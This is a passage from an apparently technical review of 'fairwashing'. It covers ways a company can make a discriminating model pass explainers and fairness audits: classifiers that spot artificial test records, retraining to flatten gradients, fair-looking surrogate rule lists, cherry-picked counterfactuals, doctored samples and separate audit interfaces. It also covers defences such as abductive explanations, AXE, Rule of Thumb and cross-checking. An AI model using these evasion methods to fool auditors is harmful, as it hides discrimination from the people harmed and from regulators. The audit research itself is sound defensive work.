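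Even a perfect generator couldn't fix this, because a method that depends only on realistic records must give the same explanation for any two models that agree on those records. The same property protects the inspector from the lender. A two-part classifier with a perfect detector agrees with its own biased rule on every real record, so the method must explain it as it would the biased rule. An inspector who wants this protection must therefore give up some ability to tell which of two linked columns a model reads.

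How much credit an unread feature wrongly receives depends on the explainer. If the model is linear, an ordinary linear regression on realistic records gives the unread feature a coefficient of exactly zero, as long as the correlation isn't perfect. But most models that need explaining aren't linear, and LIME usually penalises complexity. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja measured how much their generators changed the explanations of honest models. On COMPAS, the average change per feature was between 0.01 and 0.05 for SHAP, which they call negligible, and between 0.02 and 0.20 for LIME, which they call considerable. These are averages over all the features, so one unread feature could have gained much more.

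Misplaced credit can still help an inspector catch proxies. But the lender could truthfully reply that its model has no gender input, and the explanation would give the inspector no way to answer.

### Looking for a switch between rules

Carmichael and Scheirer, who repeated the attack as described in the previous section, kept the usual artificial records but checked the model's outputs on them for anomalies. Their method compares the output on each artificial record with the outputs on the most similar real records. For example, a model might label nearly every real African-American defendant high risk but label an artificial one with similar features low risk. Many such anomalies suggest that the model applies a second rule to artificial records. The inspector can then drop the suspicious records before computing the explanation. In their tests on real-world data, this method detected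 the original attack and reduced its effect on both LIME and SHAP.

Detection seems the more dependable half of the method. In the simplest case, with one random decoy and a perfect detector, the model's answer to an artificial record looks odd only if the decoy and race would lead to different decisions. Once the inspector drops those records, race and the decoy match in all the others, and a linear surrogate can't separate their effects. The explanation recovers only if the lender's detector mistakes some artificial records for real ones. A lender that knew about the check could also choose a harmless rule that seldom disagrees with the biased one, although such a rule would tend to look biased.

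### Sets of features that settle a decision

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, took a different route, through logic. An *abductive explanation* is a smallest sufficient set of features: as long as they keep their values, the decision stays the same whatever happens to the others. Formally, a set $S$ is sufficient for a person $x$ if

$$y_S=x_S\;\Rightarrow\;f(y)=f(x)\qquad\text{for every possible input }y,$$

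and it is an abductive explanation if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient.

Biradar and colleagues give the example of a lender that approves anyone over 20 who wants the money for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who qualifies on all three grounds has three abductive explanations: age together with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. Showing the applicant only one would be misleading, so they score each feature using all the explanations. One score counts the explanations that contain the feature, which gives all four features a 1 in this example. Another counts each explanation as 1 divided by its size, so age and purpose get ½ each. A third, the responsibility index, uses only the smallest explanation that contains the feature, and it gives the same result as the second here.

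A two-part classifier can't easily fool abductive explanations, even though their definition covers every possible input, including unrealistic ones. The method in effect contains a flip test. If changing only a defendant's race changes the decision, no set of features that leaves out race is sufficient to guarantee that decision, so race must be in every abductive explanation. When the biased rule uses race alone, this is true for everyone whose record still looks real after the change.

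The results fit the argument. With two decoys on COMPAS, the three scores ranked race first for 85% to 92% of defendants under the attack on LIME, and for 87% to 95% under the attack on SHAP. LIME itself never ranked race first, and SHAP did so for 42% of defendants. Biradar and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to defendants whom the detector mistook for artificial records. On German credit, gender came first for at least 87% of borrowers. However, ties counted as first place, and the responsibility index also ranked each decoy first for about 60% of the COMPAS defendants, so an inspector would often have seen race and the decoys tied for first.

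The main drawback is the amount of computation required. For most common kinds of model, finding even one abductive explanation is intractable in general and requires specialised solvers, and computing these scores requires finding all of them. The solvers also need access to the model's internal structure, so a lender could block the method by offering only a query interface. Biradar and colleagues tested only the original attack. But the argument about flips doesn't depend on the detector, and a lender could escape it only by keeping the decision the same when race changes.

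### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

*SHLIME*, from 2025, proposes an explainer that needs much less computation. It multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, in an attempt to combine LIME's resistance to mediocre detectors with SHAP's more gradual decline as detectors improve. On COMPAS, its accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then fell more gradually than LIME's.

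Multiplying LIME and SHAP scores is an odd way to combine them when one explainer may have been fooled. For example, with a classifier built to fool only LIME, LIME gives race a score near 0 and the decoy 0.42, while SHAP gives race a high score and the decoy almost nothing. Both products are close to zero, which hides the disagreement between the explainers that was the best evidence of deception. Multiplying also loses the direction of an effect, since two negative scores make a positive one.

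The paper uses detectors trained against LIME or SHAP but none built to target the combination, which it acknowledges as a limitation. It also doesn't test whether the products are good explanations of ordinary models. Its contribution beyond the earlier work is a curve showing how the combination performs against better and worse detectors.

### Explanations from past decisions

The 2026 papers go further by working from records of real people and the decisions the model has already made about them, so a detector has no artificial inputs to find.

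*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) presents AXE, a method that grades explanations but doesn't produce them. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons.) For each person, AXE takes the few features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the people in the data who are most similar on those features alone. It then guesses the model's decision about the person from its decisions about those similar people. An explanation gets a high grade if such guesses are usually right.

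The team wrote competing explanations by hand for ten two-part classifiers on the three datasets. Some named the sensitive feature as the most important, and others named a decoy or an unrelated feature. AXE scored the correct explanation highest for all ten classifiers, at 0.955 or more, while the decoys got between 0.68 and 0.77. Two older measures scored a decoy above the correct explanation, one for three of the classifiers and the other for seven. Both measures query the model with some of a person's features changed, so the attack fools them much as it fools LIME. A column of random zeros and ones should predict the COMPAS decisions about half the time, but AXE gave it about 0.75, and the paper doesn't explain why.

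These classifiers decide by race or gender alone, which makes the test easy for AXE. Suppose instead that a lender approves 40% of men and 20% of women. The best guess for either group is "refused", which is right 70% of the time if there are equal numbers of men and women. Knowing the gender doesn't improve the guess, so the gap of 20 percentage points adds nothing to gender's grade when the explanation names only one feature.

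Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, turn the same principle into an explainer. It fits one additive model to all the past decisions $C(x)$:

$$C(x)\approx F\Big(G+\sum_{j\in J}f_j(x_j)\Big).$$

Here $f_j(x_j)$ is the score for feature $j$ at this person's value, $G$ is the starting guess when nothing is known about a person, and $F$ converts the total to a probability. The method is unusual in its use of the set $J$, which changes at each training step because the software hides a random selection of features, a technique called *dropout*. The model is trained to predict as well as possible from the rest, so the scores show how much each feature helps when others may be missing. Because the method fits probabilities, it would detect the 20-point gap that AXE misses.

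In each of ten experiments with the original attack, the explainer ranked the sensitive feature first for more than 89% of people, and in six it did so for everyone. It took 0.6 seconds to explain 618 COMPAS decisions, compared with 20 seconds for LIME and 70 for SHAP. Rawal and colleagues argue that it would suit regulators who may inspect a company's data and outputs under the EU's AI Act but can't submit new queries.

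Dropout brings back the trade-off of realistic sampling in a form that is easy to calculate. Take two features, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $\rho$. The model's output is simply the first feature. If each feature stays visible with probability $p$, and training minimises squared error, the best coefficients are

$$a_1=\frac{1-p\rho^2}{1-p^2\rho^2},\qquad a_2=\frac{\rho\,(1-p)}{1-p^2\rho^2}.$$

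Without dropout, $p=1$ and the coefficients are 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, which the classifier doesn't read. With $p=\tfrac12$ and a correlation of 0.8, the coefficients are 0.81 and 0.48. The second feature's coefficient is no longer zero because that feature helps predict the classifier's output whenever dropout hides the first.

Rawal and colleagues treat this as an advantage. They tested a language model that sorted CVs and had received only the CV summary. When they added race, gender and political orientation to the explanation, all three had negligible importance. An inspector could run the same test on the model of a lender that has deleted its gender column. A high importance score for gender would suggest that the model uses a proxy, because it couldn't have read the column itself.

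The opposite mistake is also possible. Rawal and colleagues transformed a diabetes dataset to make age uninformative, and Rule of Thumb gave age almost no importance. LIME and SHAP gave age some importance, presumably because changing it alone still changed the model's output. Rule of Thumb's result suits a scientist studying diabetes, but an inspector would want to know that age still affected the output.

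A lender could design a model to exploit this weakness. It might approve men under 40 and women over 40 and refuse everyone else. Changing any applicant's gender would then change the decision. But if applicants were spread evenly across the four groups, neither gender nor age alone would predict who gets a loan, so an additive model would give both a score of zero. AXE would rate an explanation that named only gender no better than a coin toss, but would give full marks to one that named both gender and age. Neither paper tested a rule of this kind. Their methods are safe from changes to a model's behaviour on artificial records, but that doesn't establish that they are safe from a lender who knows how they work.

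### Networks retrained with a gradient penalty

No one has tried any of these defences on networks like those of Dimanov and colleagues, which hide a feature by flattening the model's response to it and have no detector to fool. The last column of the table therefore gives predictions based on how each method works.

| Defence | What the inspector needs | Attack tested | Result against the original attack | Likely value against a gradient penalty |
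|---|---|---|---|---|
| gLIME and gSHAP with trees | Queries and training data | Original and adapted | Race first for 93% to 100% on COMPAS (one decoy) | Little, except through correlated features |
| Carmichael and Scheirer's check | Queries and real records | Original | Detected the attack and reduced its effect | None |
| Logic-based scores | The full model and a solver | Original | Race first for 85% to 95% on COMPAS (two decoys) | High if gender still changes decisions, but hard to compute |
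| SHLIME | Queries | Original | Accuracy above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached 0.75 | None |
| AXE | Records and past decisions | Original | Correct explanation graded highest for 10 of 10 models | Some, if gender predicts decisions |
| Rule of Thumb | Records and past decisions | Original | Sensitive feature first for over 89% in every experiment | Some, if gender predicts decisions |

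A retrained network applies the same function to real and artificial records, so there is no second rule for Carmichael and Scheirer's check to detect. SHLIME would multiply two scores that the retraining has probably already made small. Realistic sampling might make gender show up in the explanations again, but only by crediting it with the effects of marital status and other linked columns.

The logic-based scores would be the most informative. If a network still made hidden use of gender and flipping gender changed someone's decision, gender would appear in all of that person's abductive explanations, however flat the slopes were. But listing all of these explanations could be impractical for a network with several hidden layers. A flip test needs only two queries to find the most important part, which is whether changing gender alone changes the decision.

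AXE and Rule of Thumb don't use slopes, so flattening the slopes changes their scores only if it also changes the network's decisions. Retraining changed about one decision in ten on Adult, and the scores would probably shift by a similarly modest amount. Both methods would still show gender as important as long as men and women got different results. The inspector couldn't use them to determine whether the network still used the gender column or had switched to proxies for gender, because both kinds of network could produce the same decisions.

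## Fairer-looking substitute models and audits that test decisions

A lender can mislead an inspector without changing its model. It keeps making decisions with the unfair model but gives the inspector a simpler surrogate, such as a short list of if-then rules, as the explanation. LIME also explains a model with a surrogate, but here the lender builds the surrogate and can choose among many candidates.

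*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) gave the word its meaning in machine learning. In its scenario, a group of people, the "suing group", complains about a company's decisions, and the company has to explain them with a surrogate model. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of this group for whom its output matches that of the company's model, and its unfairness is its demographic parity gap. The company wants a surrogate with high fidelity, so that it looks like a true description of the company's model, but with a much smaller gap than that model has.

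### Searching for a fairer copy

Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program, LaundryML, that looks for rule lists with a low value of

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{error}+\beta\cdot\text{unfairness}+\lambda K .$$

The error is the share of people for whom the rule list and the model disagree, $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ sets how much fidelity the company will give up for a smaller gap. The program needs only the model's decisions. They used it to explain random forests trained on Adult and COMPAS. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. For each dataset they ran 12 settings and kept 50 rule lists from each. Among the rule lists whose gap was at most half the forest's, they chose the one with the highest fidelity.

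| Dataset and sensitive feature | Gap in the forest | Gap in the rule list | Fidelity | Rank of the feature, forest | Rank, rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% | 2nd | Last |
| COMPAS, race | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% | 5th | 13th |

The ranks come from FairML, a tool that measures how much each feature affects a model's output. FairML ranked the features correctly in both cases, but the second ranking describes a model that made none of the decisions. The COMPAS surrogate imitates the forest poorly. It disagrees with the forest on about one defendant in four, so an auditor who required 90% fidelity would have rejected it.

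A second version of the program explains one unfavourable decision at a time. For each of 2,634 women whom the Adult forest had placed in the lower income bracket, it looked for a rule list that gave her the same result and had a small gap among the people most similar to her. At the highest setting of $\beta$, every woman got a rule list with no gap. This test is easy to pass because the rule list has to match only one decision. A rule list that placed all these people in the lower bracket would match it and have a gap of zero.

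### Why high fidelity leaves room for a smaller gap

A short calculation shows how little fidelity a company has to sacrifice. Suppose the model's gap is $\Delta$ and the smaller group makes up a share $\pi$ of the people. Changing the decisions for a fraction $\Delta$ of the smaller group closes the gap, and it affects only $\pi\Delta$ of all the people. A surrogate can therefore have no gap and a fidelity of up to

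$$1-\pi\Delta .$$

For the forest trained on Adult, the gap is 0.13 and about a third of the people are women, so a surrogate that looks perfectly fair could match the forest's predictions for about 95.7% of people. Halving the gap would lower fidelity by only about two points. The rule list in the table lost nine points, presumably because a few rules cannot closely approximate a forest, whether or not they are chosen to look fair.

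Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured this trade-off more widely, with four datasets, four kinds of model, three kinds of surrogate and four fairness metrics. For each combination, they found the surrogates with the best fidelity at each permitted level of unfairness. Among surrogates based on logistic regression, those with at most half of the model's unfairness had fidelity above 92% on Adult, 96% on Bank, 90% on a set of Taiwanese credit-card records and 81% on COMPAS. The formula suggests that COMPAS was hardest because its models had gaps of 24 to 28 points, compared with 16 or 17 on Adult, so halving the gap required a larger reduction.

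An inspector may not be able to catch a tailored surrogate by trying it on other people. The 2021 study built each surrogate on one sixth of the data and evaluated it on another sixth that the company had not seen. Fidelity and unfairness were similar in both. A company can therefore reuse a surrogate made for one complaint to answer later ones.

The surrogates also closely matched models they weren't trained to imitate. In one test on Adult, a surrogate agreed with the neural network it imitated for 95% of people, and with three other kinds of model for 93% to 95%. Models trained on the same data often agree about most people, which helps explain this result. If two models agree about a share $a$ of people, a surrogate with fidelity $F$ to one has a fidelity of at least $F+a-1$ to the other. When $F$ and $a$ are both 95%, the surrogate's fidelity to the second model is at least 90%. A company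 could therefore update its model and keep its old explanation.

Since fidelity doesn't reveal the problem, Aïvodji and colleagues proposed measuring the range of unfairness among all surrogates that reach a given fidelity. If every close imitation has about the same gap as the model, the company can't choose one that looks much fairer. If the range reaches down to zero, a fair-looking surrogate is no evidence of a fair model. The range was wider on Adult than on COMPAS, in line with the other results. But computing the range requires the model's decisions and each person's group, which are enough to calculate the model's own gap directly. The range is more useful as a reason for regulators to refuse surrogates as evidence of fairness.

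Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a 2022 proposal that compares a surrogate's fidelity across groups and treats a large difference as a warning. But fidelity measures only how often the surrogate agrees with the model, and the direction of the disagreements matters more. Suppose the surrogate differs from the model only by approving an extra 5% of all women and refusing an extra 5% of all men. Its fidelity is 95% for both groups, yet the gap in approval rates between men and women has shrunk by 10 points.

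### Whether misleading explanations win trust

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether such explanations change people's minds. They recruited 47 law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions and showed them the 37 features in a set of American bail records. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

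The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two preferred features. They made it a readable set of rules so that they could show some students the model itself. They wrote three explanations of it, each with a fidelity between 97% and 99%, and randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model or one of the explanations. They asked each student whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

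| What the student saw | Race and gender shown | Preferred features shown | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation with only the preferred features | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so 9.1% is presumably one person out of eleven. Lakkaraju and Bastani say that the last explanation made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, but that ratio would have halved if one more student in the first group had trusted it. The main effect is more secure, because a split as uneven as one in eleven against seven in ten would occur less than 1% of the time if removing race and gender made no difference. The difference between 70% and 88% amounts to one or two people and could easily be chance. The students'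 written reasons also focused on whether race and gender appeared, even though the instructions had warned them that the explanations showed correlations and not causes.

Six other students could question the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Interactive questioning may therefore be a remedy, but six people are too few to establish that.

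Unlike LaundryML's explanations, these deceive by removing race from the description while barely changing the outcomes. With two groups of equal size, the gap in outcomes under a surrogate with 98.2% fidelity can differ from the model's gap by at most 3.6 percentage points. An inspector who calculated the surrogate's outcomes would therefore find nearly all of the unfairness that is missing from its rules.

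Lakkaraju and Bastani also worked out when such an explanation exists. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the share of people the best ordinary explanation gets wrong. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be how often the best model without race and gender disagrees with the original, and let $\varepsilon_A$ be the extra error from leaving both features out when explaining that second model. Then some explanation without race and gender disagrees with the original for at most

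$$\varepsilon_0+2\varepsilon_R+\varepsilon_A$$

of people. If other columns reveal race almost perfectly, $\varepsilon_R$ is close to zero, and $\varepsilon_A$ should be small because the second model doesn't use race. The explanation can then be nearly as accurate as an honest one.

### Choosing among true explanations

A company can mislead an applicant even if everything it tells her is true. This is easy with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to approval, because one refusal usually has many of them. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a lender tells a woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender had said it prefers explanations with few changes, so by its own rule it should have given her the explanation about her sex.

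They define cherry-picking by that standard. The lender states which models and search methods it uses and a score $u$ that ranks the results. Leaving ties aside, an explanation $e$ for applicant $x$ is cherry-picked if the stated procedure could also have produced some $e'$ with

$$u(x,e')>u(x,e).$$

The weakness is that the lender can choose the score after seeing the candidates. In another example, one explanation changes a woman's gender and raises her income by €3,000, while another raises her income by €1,000, makes her job permanent and makes her a year older. The first is better if the score counts changes (two against three), but the second is better if it measures distance on rescaled features (1.025 against 1.044). Both scores are standard, so a lender that wants to keep gender out of the explanation can announce the distance score and appear to have followed it.

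Hinns and colleagues used the Adult dataset to test what an auditor could detect when a lender avoided any explanation involving sex, relationship or marital status. They first gave the auditor the code, the model and the random seeds. When the lender claimed to minimise distance, the auditor could rerun the search and find better explanations that the lender had passed over. When the lender claimed to minimise the number of changes, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in the first hundred. At a rate of 8%, an auditor who checks ten randomly chosen cases has a 43% chance of finding no discrepancies, and would need to check about 36 to reduce that chance to 5%.

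Without the seeds, the auditor has to rely on the general quality of the explanations. The search method tested tries random changes and stops at the first that works, so its results vary a good deal from run to run. The experiment compared 100 pairs of runs, with each run averaged over 500 people. One run in each pair could change any feature, and the other had to avoid the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes, which made its explanations better by the usual measure, so quality scores could not expose the restriction.

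Detection is practically hopeless for someone who has only the explanations. In rare cases, the explanations contradict what the lender says about its model, for instance when the lender says the model is linear but they describe a pattern that no linear model could produce. Hinns and colleagues recommend that regulators set the explanation procedure in advance, including the score, the search method and the seeds. Rerunning the code can confirm that an explanation fits the stated procedure, but not that the lender tried nothing else.

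Their tests leave out the most direct check, a flip test. An auditor who can query the model could run one on the refused woman and see that her gender decided the outcome, without having to guess what the lender withheld.

### What group outcomes show

An audit can compare approval rates for men and women without relying on explanations. These rates reflect every way gender affects decisions, whether the model reads the gender column, infers gender from occupation or applies a hidden rule to real applicants. Flattening a gradient or publishing a fairer-looking surrogate doesn't change them. Courts have long considered outcomes too. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* that the US Supreme Court's 1971 judgment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* applied to hiring practices with unequal effects even if they did not use the protected attribute.

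A difference in outcome rates doesn't show what caused it. In one dataset of healthcare biographies, the language model Llama 3.1 classified 30.0% of the women and 2.8% of the men as nurses. Measured by demographic parity, this is a gap of 27 points, although many of the women may have been nurses. Equal opportunity accounts for this by comparing only actual nurses, but the inspector then needs to know everyone's true occupation. For loans, the inspector would need to know whether each applicant would have repaid, which nobody observes for people who were refused.

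Equal approval rates can also hide discrimination. The previous section's imaginary lender, which approves men under 40 and women over 40, approves half of each gender if half the applicants of each gender are under 40. A flip test detects this lender's discrimination but misses a lender that discriminates through occupation, so an inspector has reason to compare approval rates as well as run a flip test.

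Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, explain why good outcome data are hard to get. The sample has to be large, it has to represent the people the model serves, and realistic records such as job applications or patient files are sensitive, with legal limits on sharing them. The size follows from the usual margin of error. If $p_M$ and $p_W$ are the approval rates among $n_M$ men and $n_W$ women, the 95% margin on the gap is about

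$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_M(1-p_M)}{n_M}+\frac{p_W(1-p_W)}{n_W}} .$$

For rates near 50%, a margin of 5 points takes about 770 people of each gender, and a margin of 2 points takes about 4,800.

The inspector also needs to know who belongs to which group, but many lenders don't record race, and some don't record gender. The inspector can guess gender from first names, but wrong guesses mix the groups and shrink the measured gap. If the two groups are the same size, a share $e$ of the guesses in each is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the decisions, a true gap of $\Delta$ is measured as $(1-2e)\Delta$. With 6% of guesses wrong, a gap of 20 points is measured as 17.6.

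### When the company supplies the sample

A company that chooses which records to hand over can doctor the sample so that its model looks fairer than it is. Lafargue and colleagues studied how much of this manipulation a supervisory authority could detect if it had the full data for comparison. Most of their tests measure how far the submitted sample lies from the full data, using one of several statistical distances. These tests flag the sample if it lies further away than 95% of random samples of the same size drawn from the full data.

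The measure of fairness was the ratio of the two groups' approval rates, for which American guidelines use a threshold of 0.8. The table shows the highest ratio that any doctored sample reached without failing any of the seven tests.

| Dataset | Ratio in the full data | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
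| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | None |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Residential mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

In four of the seven datasets, no undetected sample came near the threshold. The income and travel time datasets started close to it, so small alterations were enough. In the bank fraud data, only about 1% of cases are positive, so changing a few of them changes the ratio a lot. In every dataset, doubling the sample size reduced how much a company could manipulate its sample without being detected, because larger honest samples resemble the full data more closely, which makes a dishonest one easier to detect.

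Each of the seven tests wrongly rejects about 5% of honest samples, so if the tests were independent, about 30% of honest companies would fail at least one. An authority should therefore treat a single failure as a reason to ask for more data. If it already holds all the records, it can calculate the true ratio without testing the sample. The tests are then mainly useful for showing that the company tried to mislead its auditor. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that authorities require large samples, keep the right to request more, and not let the company choose the sample freely.

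### When the company controls the answers

Even a perfect sample is useless if the company uses a different model to answer the auditor than it uses on the public. According to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026), audits under the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act work in practice through special interfaces that the company provides. The paper cites researchers who found large discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections.

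An auditor who sees only the special interface can't detect a careful substitution, because any set of answers that passes the fairness test could also have come from an honest company with a fair model. More queries would only give the auditor a more precise measurement of the substitute.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose checking some of a company's answers against a second source that the company doesn't adjust for the audit, such as the decisions that ordinary users receive. The Austrian phone-contract case involved this kind of mismatch between answer and decision, since the company reported a good credit standing to the customer but based its decision on a poor one.

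The two sources rarely line up perfectly. A hiring company's audit interface might have a field for gender, while its public site accepts only a CV, so the auditor has to infer gender from the name. Honest companies will then show some mismatches too. Suppose the matching method is right with probability $p$ and the company has altered a share $\gamma$ of the answers. The chance of a mismatch is $1-p$ for an honest company and

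$$\gamma p+(1-\gamma)(1-p)$$

for a dishonest one. The auditor counts the mismatches and accuses the company of manipulation only if there are more than an honest company would produce 95% of the time.

A simulation of this used the Adult dataset and a model whose ratio of approval rates was 0.24. To appear to meet the 0.8 threshold, the model's audit version had to change 32% of its refusals of women into approvals. The auditor had 750 queries and guessed gender from the last letter of French first names, which was right 94.2% of the time. The auditor had a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation when it used 127 of the queries for cross-checks.

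That figure is lower than the formula implies. An honest company would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 checks, and about 12 would be suspicious. If the company had altered 32% of all answers, the auditor could expect about 43 mismatches and would almost certainly detect the changes. But the company could alter answers only for women whom the model refused, and they make up less than a third of the people in Adult. That would produce about 18 mismatches, which the auditor should still find suspicious more than 70% of the time. The result suggests that a modest number of checks can work, but it does not give a precise detection rate.

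The cross-checks need few comparisons because they don't have to measure the gap. An auditor who tried to estimate it from 127 people, a third of them women, would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points when approval rates are near 50%. With the same number of comparisons, the auditor can find that the two sources disagree and then demand better data.

The auditor must measure the matching method's accuracy independently, because a company that supplied the figure could overstate the expected error and pass off its own alterations as noise. The company must also be unable to recognise the auditor on its public site. Auditors can disguise their visits, but the audit then depends on whether the company can still detect them, much as two-part classifiers could fool explainers only if they could tell a test from a real case.

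### Sharing an audit among many parties

Hospitals, employers and charities may each hold a few hundred suitable records that they can't share. Biswas and colleagues' system, published in October 2026, lets them audit a language model together. Each auditor queries the model about its own records and passes on four counts: the number of people it asked about in each of two groups, and the number in each group who got a positive answer. The others add up the counts and calculate a single gap in demographic parity.

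Adding the auditors' counts gives the gap for all the records together, which can be quite different from the average of their separate gaps. Suppose one auditor finds that a model approves 9 of 10 men and 72 of 90 women, and another finds that it approves 27 of 90 men and 2 of 10 women. Each sees a gap of 10 points in favour of men. Together, the model approves 36% of the men and 74% of the women. The combined gap is the right figure for demographic parity if the records jointly represent the population, but it doesn't show that men did better in both audits, so the separate figures would be worth publishing too.

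Some auditors might secretly work for the model's provider and report false counts. Nobody else can check them, since the records stay private. Common defences discard the most unusual reports, but an honest hospital with unusual patients looks unusual too. Biswas and colleagues instead spread the audit over many rounds and compare each auditor's new report with its own earlier ones. If an auditor's past rate of positive answers in a group is $r$, and its new report claims $s$ positives among $m$ people, the discrepancy is

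$$z=\frac{s-mr}{\sqrt{mr(1-r)}} .$$

The system calculates this discrepancy for both groups and for the mix of groups. It takes the largest absolute value, capped at 8, as $S$ and multiplies the new counts by $1/(1+S)^2$. If an auditor with a past positive rate of 20% reports 60 positives among 150 people, the discrepancy is about 6, so the new counts keep only 2% of their weight.

They tested the system with 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones, using three unfair cases from a set of biographies that Llama 3.1 had sorted by occupation.

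| How the auditors combine reports | Unfair model passes as fair | Average error in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 97% | 15.8 points |
| Median | 24% | 13.5 points |
| Average without the extremes | 41% | 9.0 points |
| Weighted by consistency | 3% | 3.4 points |

The weighted method failed only in the mildest of the three cases, where the gap was 6.3 points and the auditors tolerated 5. In that case, the model passed as fair in 20% of the runs with 19 dishonest auditors.

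The dishonest auditors in these tests kept adjusting their reports as the honest ones came in, which is the behaviour the method is meant to detect. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that auditors who lie consistently can evade checks based on past behaviour, but argue that these auditors could no longer cancel out the honest reports. They also assume that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate and that the provider answers audit queries as it answers everyone else's. If the provider recognised the auditors and gave them all a fairer model's answers, their counts would be consistent from round to round, but the combined gap would still be wrong.

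## Why agreement among explainers is weak evidence

An inspector who distrusts one explainer can run several, but the chance that they all make the same mistake depends on what the lender has done. If they all rank gender near the bottom, the result looks much stronger than one low ranking because different methods seem unlikely to all be wrong in the same way. However, the main attacks changed different things, and some misled many more explainers than others.

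| Experiment | What the attacker changed | Explainers misled | Did the effect transfer? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heo and colleagues, 2019 | Weights of image networks | Grad-CAM or relevance propagation, whichever the penalty targeted | Unevenly, and sometimes hardly at all | Comparing explainers, and removing parts of the image |
| Noppel and colleagues, 2022 | Weights, with a hidden trigger | The targeted explainer | Rarely | Other explainers, and recomputing the batch statistics |
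| Dimanov and colleagues, 2020 | Weights, using a penalty on one gradient | All six tried | Yes | LIME kept traces, and group outcomes still show any unfairness |
| Anders and colleagues, 2020 | Slopes off the data manifold | Four gradient-based methods | Yes, among gradient methods | Projection onto the manifold |
| Slack and colleagues, 2020 | A second rule for artificial records | LIME or KernelSHAP | From SHAP to LIME in part, but not the reverse | The other explainer, and past decisions |
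| Slack and colleagues, 2021 | Weights, to misdirect a counterfactual search | Four search methods | Not tested | Starting the search from a random point |
| Aïvodji and colleagues, 2019 | Only the surrogate given to the inspector | Any explainer run on the surrogate | Not applicable | The real model's decisions |

When an attack fooled some explanation methods but not others, an inspector could notice the disagreement. The classifiers that fooled LIME but not SHAP, for example, would have produced conflicting rankings. Dimanov and colleagues' retraining gave an inspector much less warning, because gender fell in all six rankings. The more methods an attack fools, the more its results look like those of a model that ignores gender.

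### What six clearances are worth

Say that an explainer *clears* a model if it ranks gender near the bottom. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of lenders' models discriminate, and that an explainer clears 20% of discriminating models and 90% of fair ones. An inspector runs six explainers on one model and all six clear it. If $a$ is the chance that a discriminating model gets all six clearances and $b$ is the chance that a fair one does, Bayes' rule gives

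$$P(\text{discriminates}\mid\text{six clearances})=\frac{0.3\,a}{0.3\,a+0.7\,b}.$$

The answer depends almost entirely on how the explainers' errors are related.

| How the errors are related | $a$ | $b$ | Chance that the model discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six err independently | $0.2^6=0.000064$ | $0.9^6=0.53$ | 0.005% |
| The six always err together | 0.2 | 0.9 | 8.7% |
| Discriminating models have been trained to pass | 0.95 | 0.9 | 31% |

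If six explainers clear a model and their errors are independent, the inspector can be almost certain that the model is fair. If the explainers always err together, the inspector learns no more from six clearances than from one. If lenders train their models to pass, six clearances should leave the inspector slightly more suspicious than at the start, because discriminating models now pass more often than fair ones.

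The last figure assumes that fair models pass all six tests 90% of the time. If false alarms on fair models were independent across tests, only 53% of fair models would pass all six, and the chance that a model with six passes discriminates would rise to 43%. Passing every test would then suggest discrimination, because a fair model would often fail at least one.

### Why explainers fail together

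Many explainers use the same gradients. For a linear model $f(x)=b+\sum_i w_ix_i$, the gradient and SmoothGrad both give feature $i$ the score $w_i$. Gradient times input and integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline both give it $w_ix_i$. An inspector who ran all four would get only two different sets of scores, both computed from the same weights. The scores differ more in a neural network, but five of the six explainers in the Dimanov experiment still used gradients of the same network. In the bank example, one pair of large weights was enough to put gender last in every ranking.

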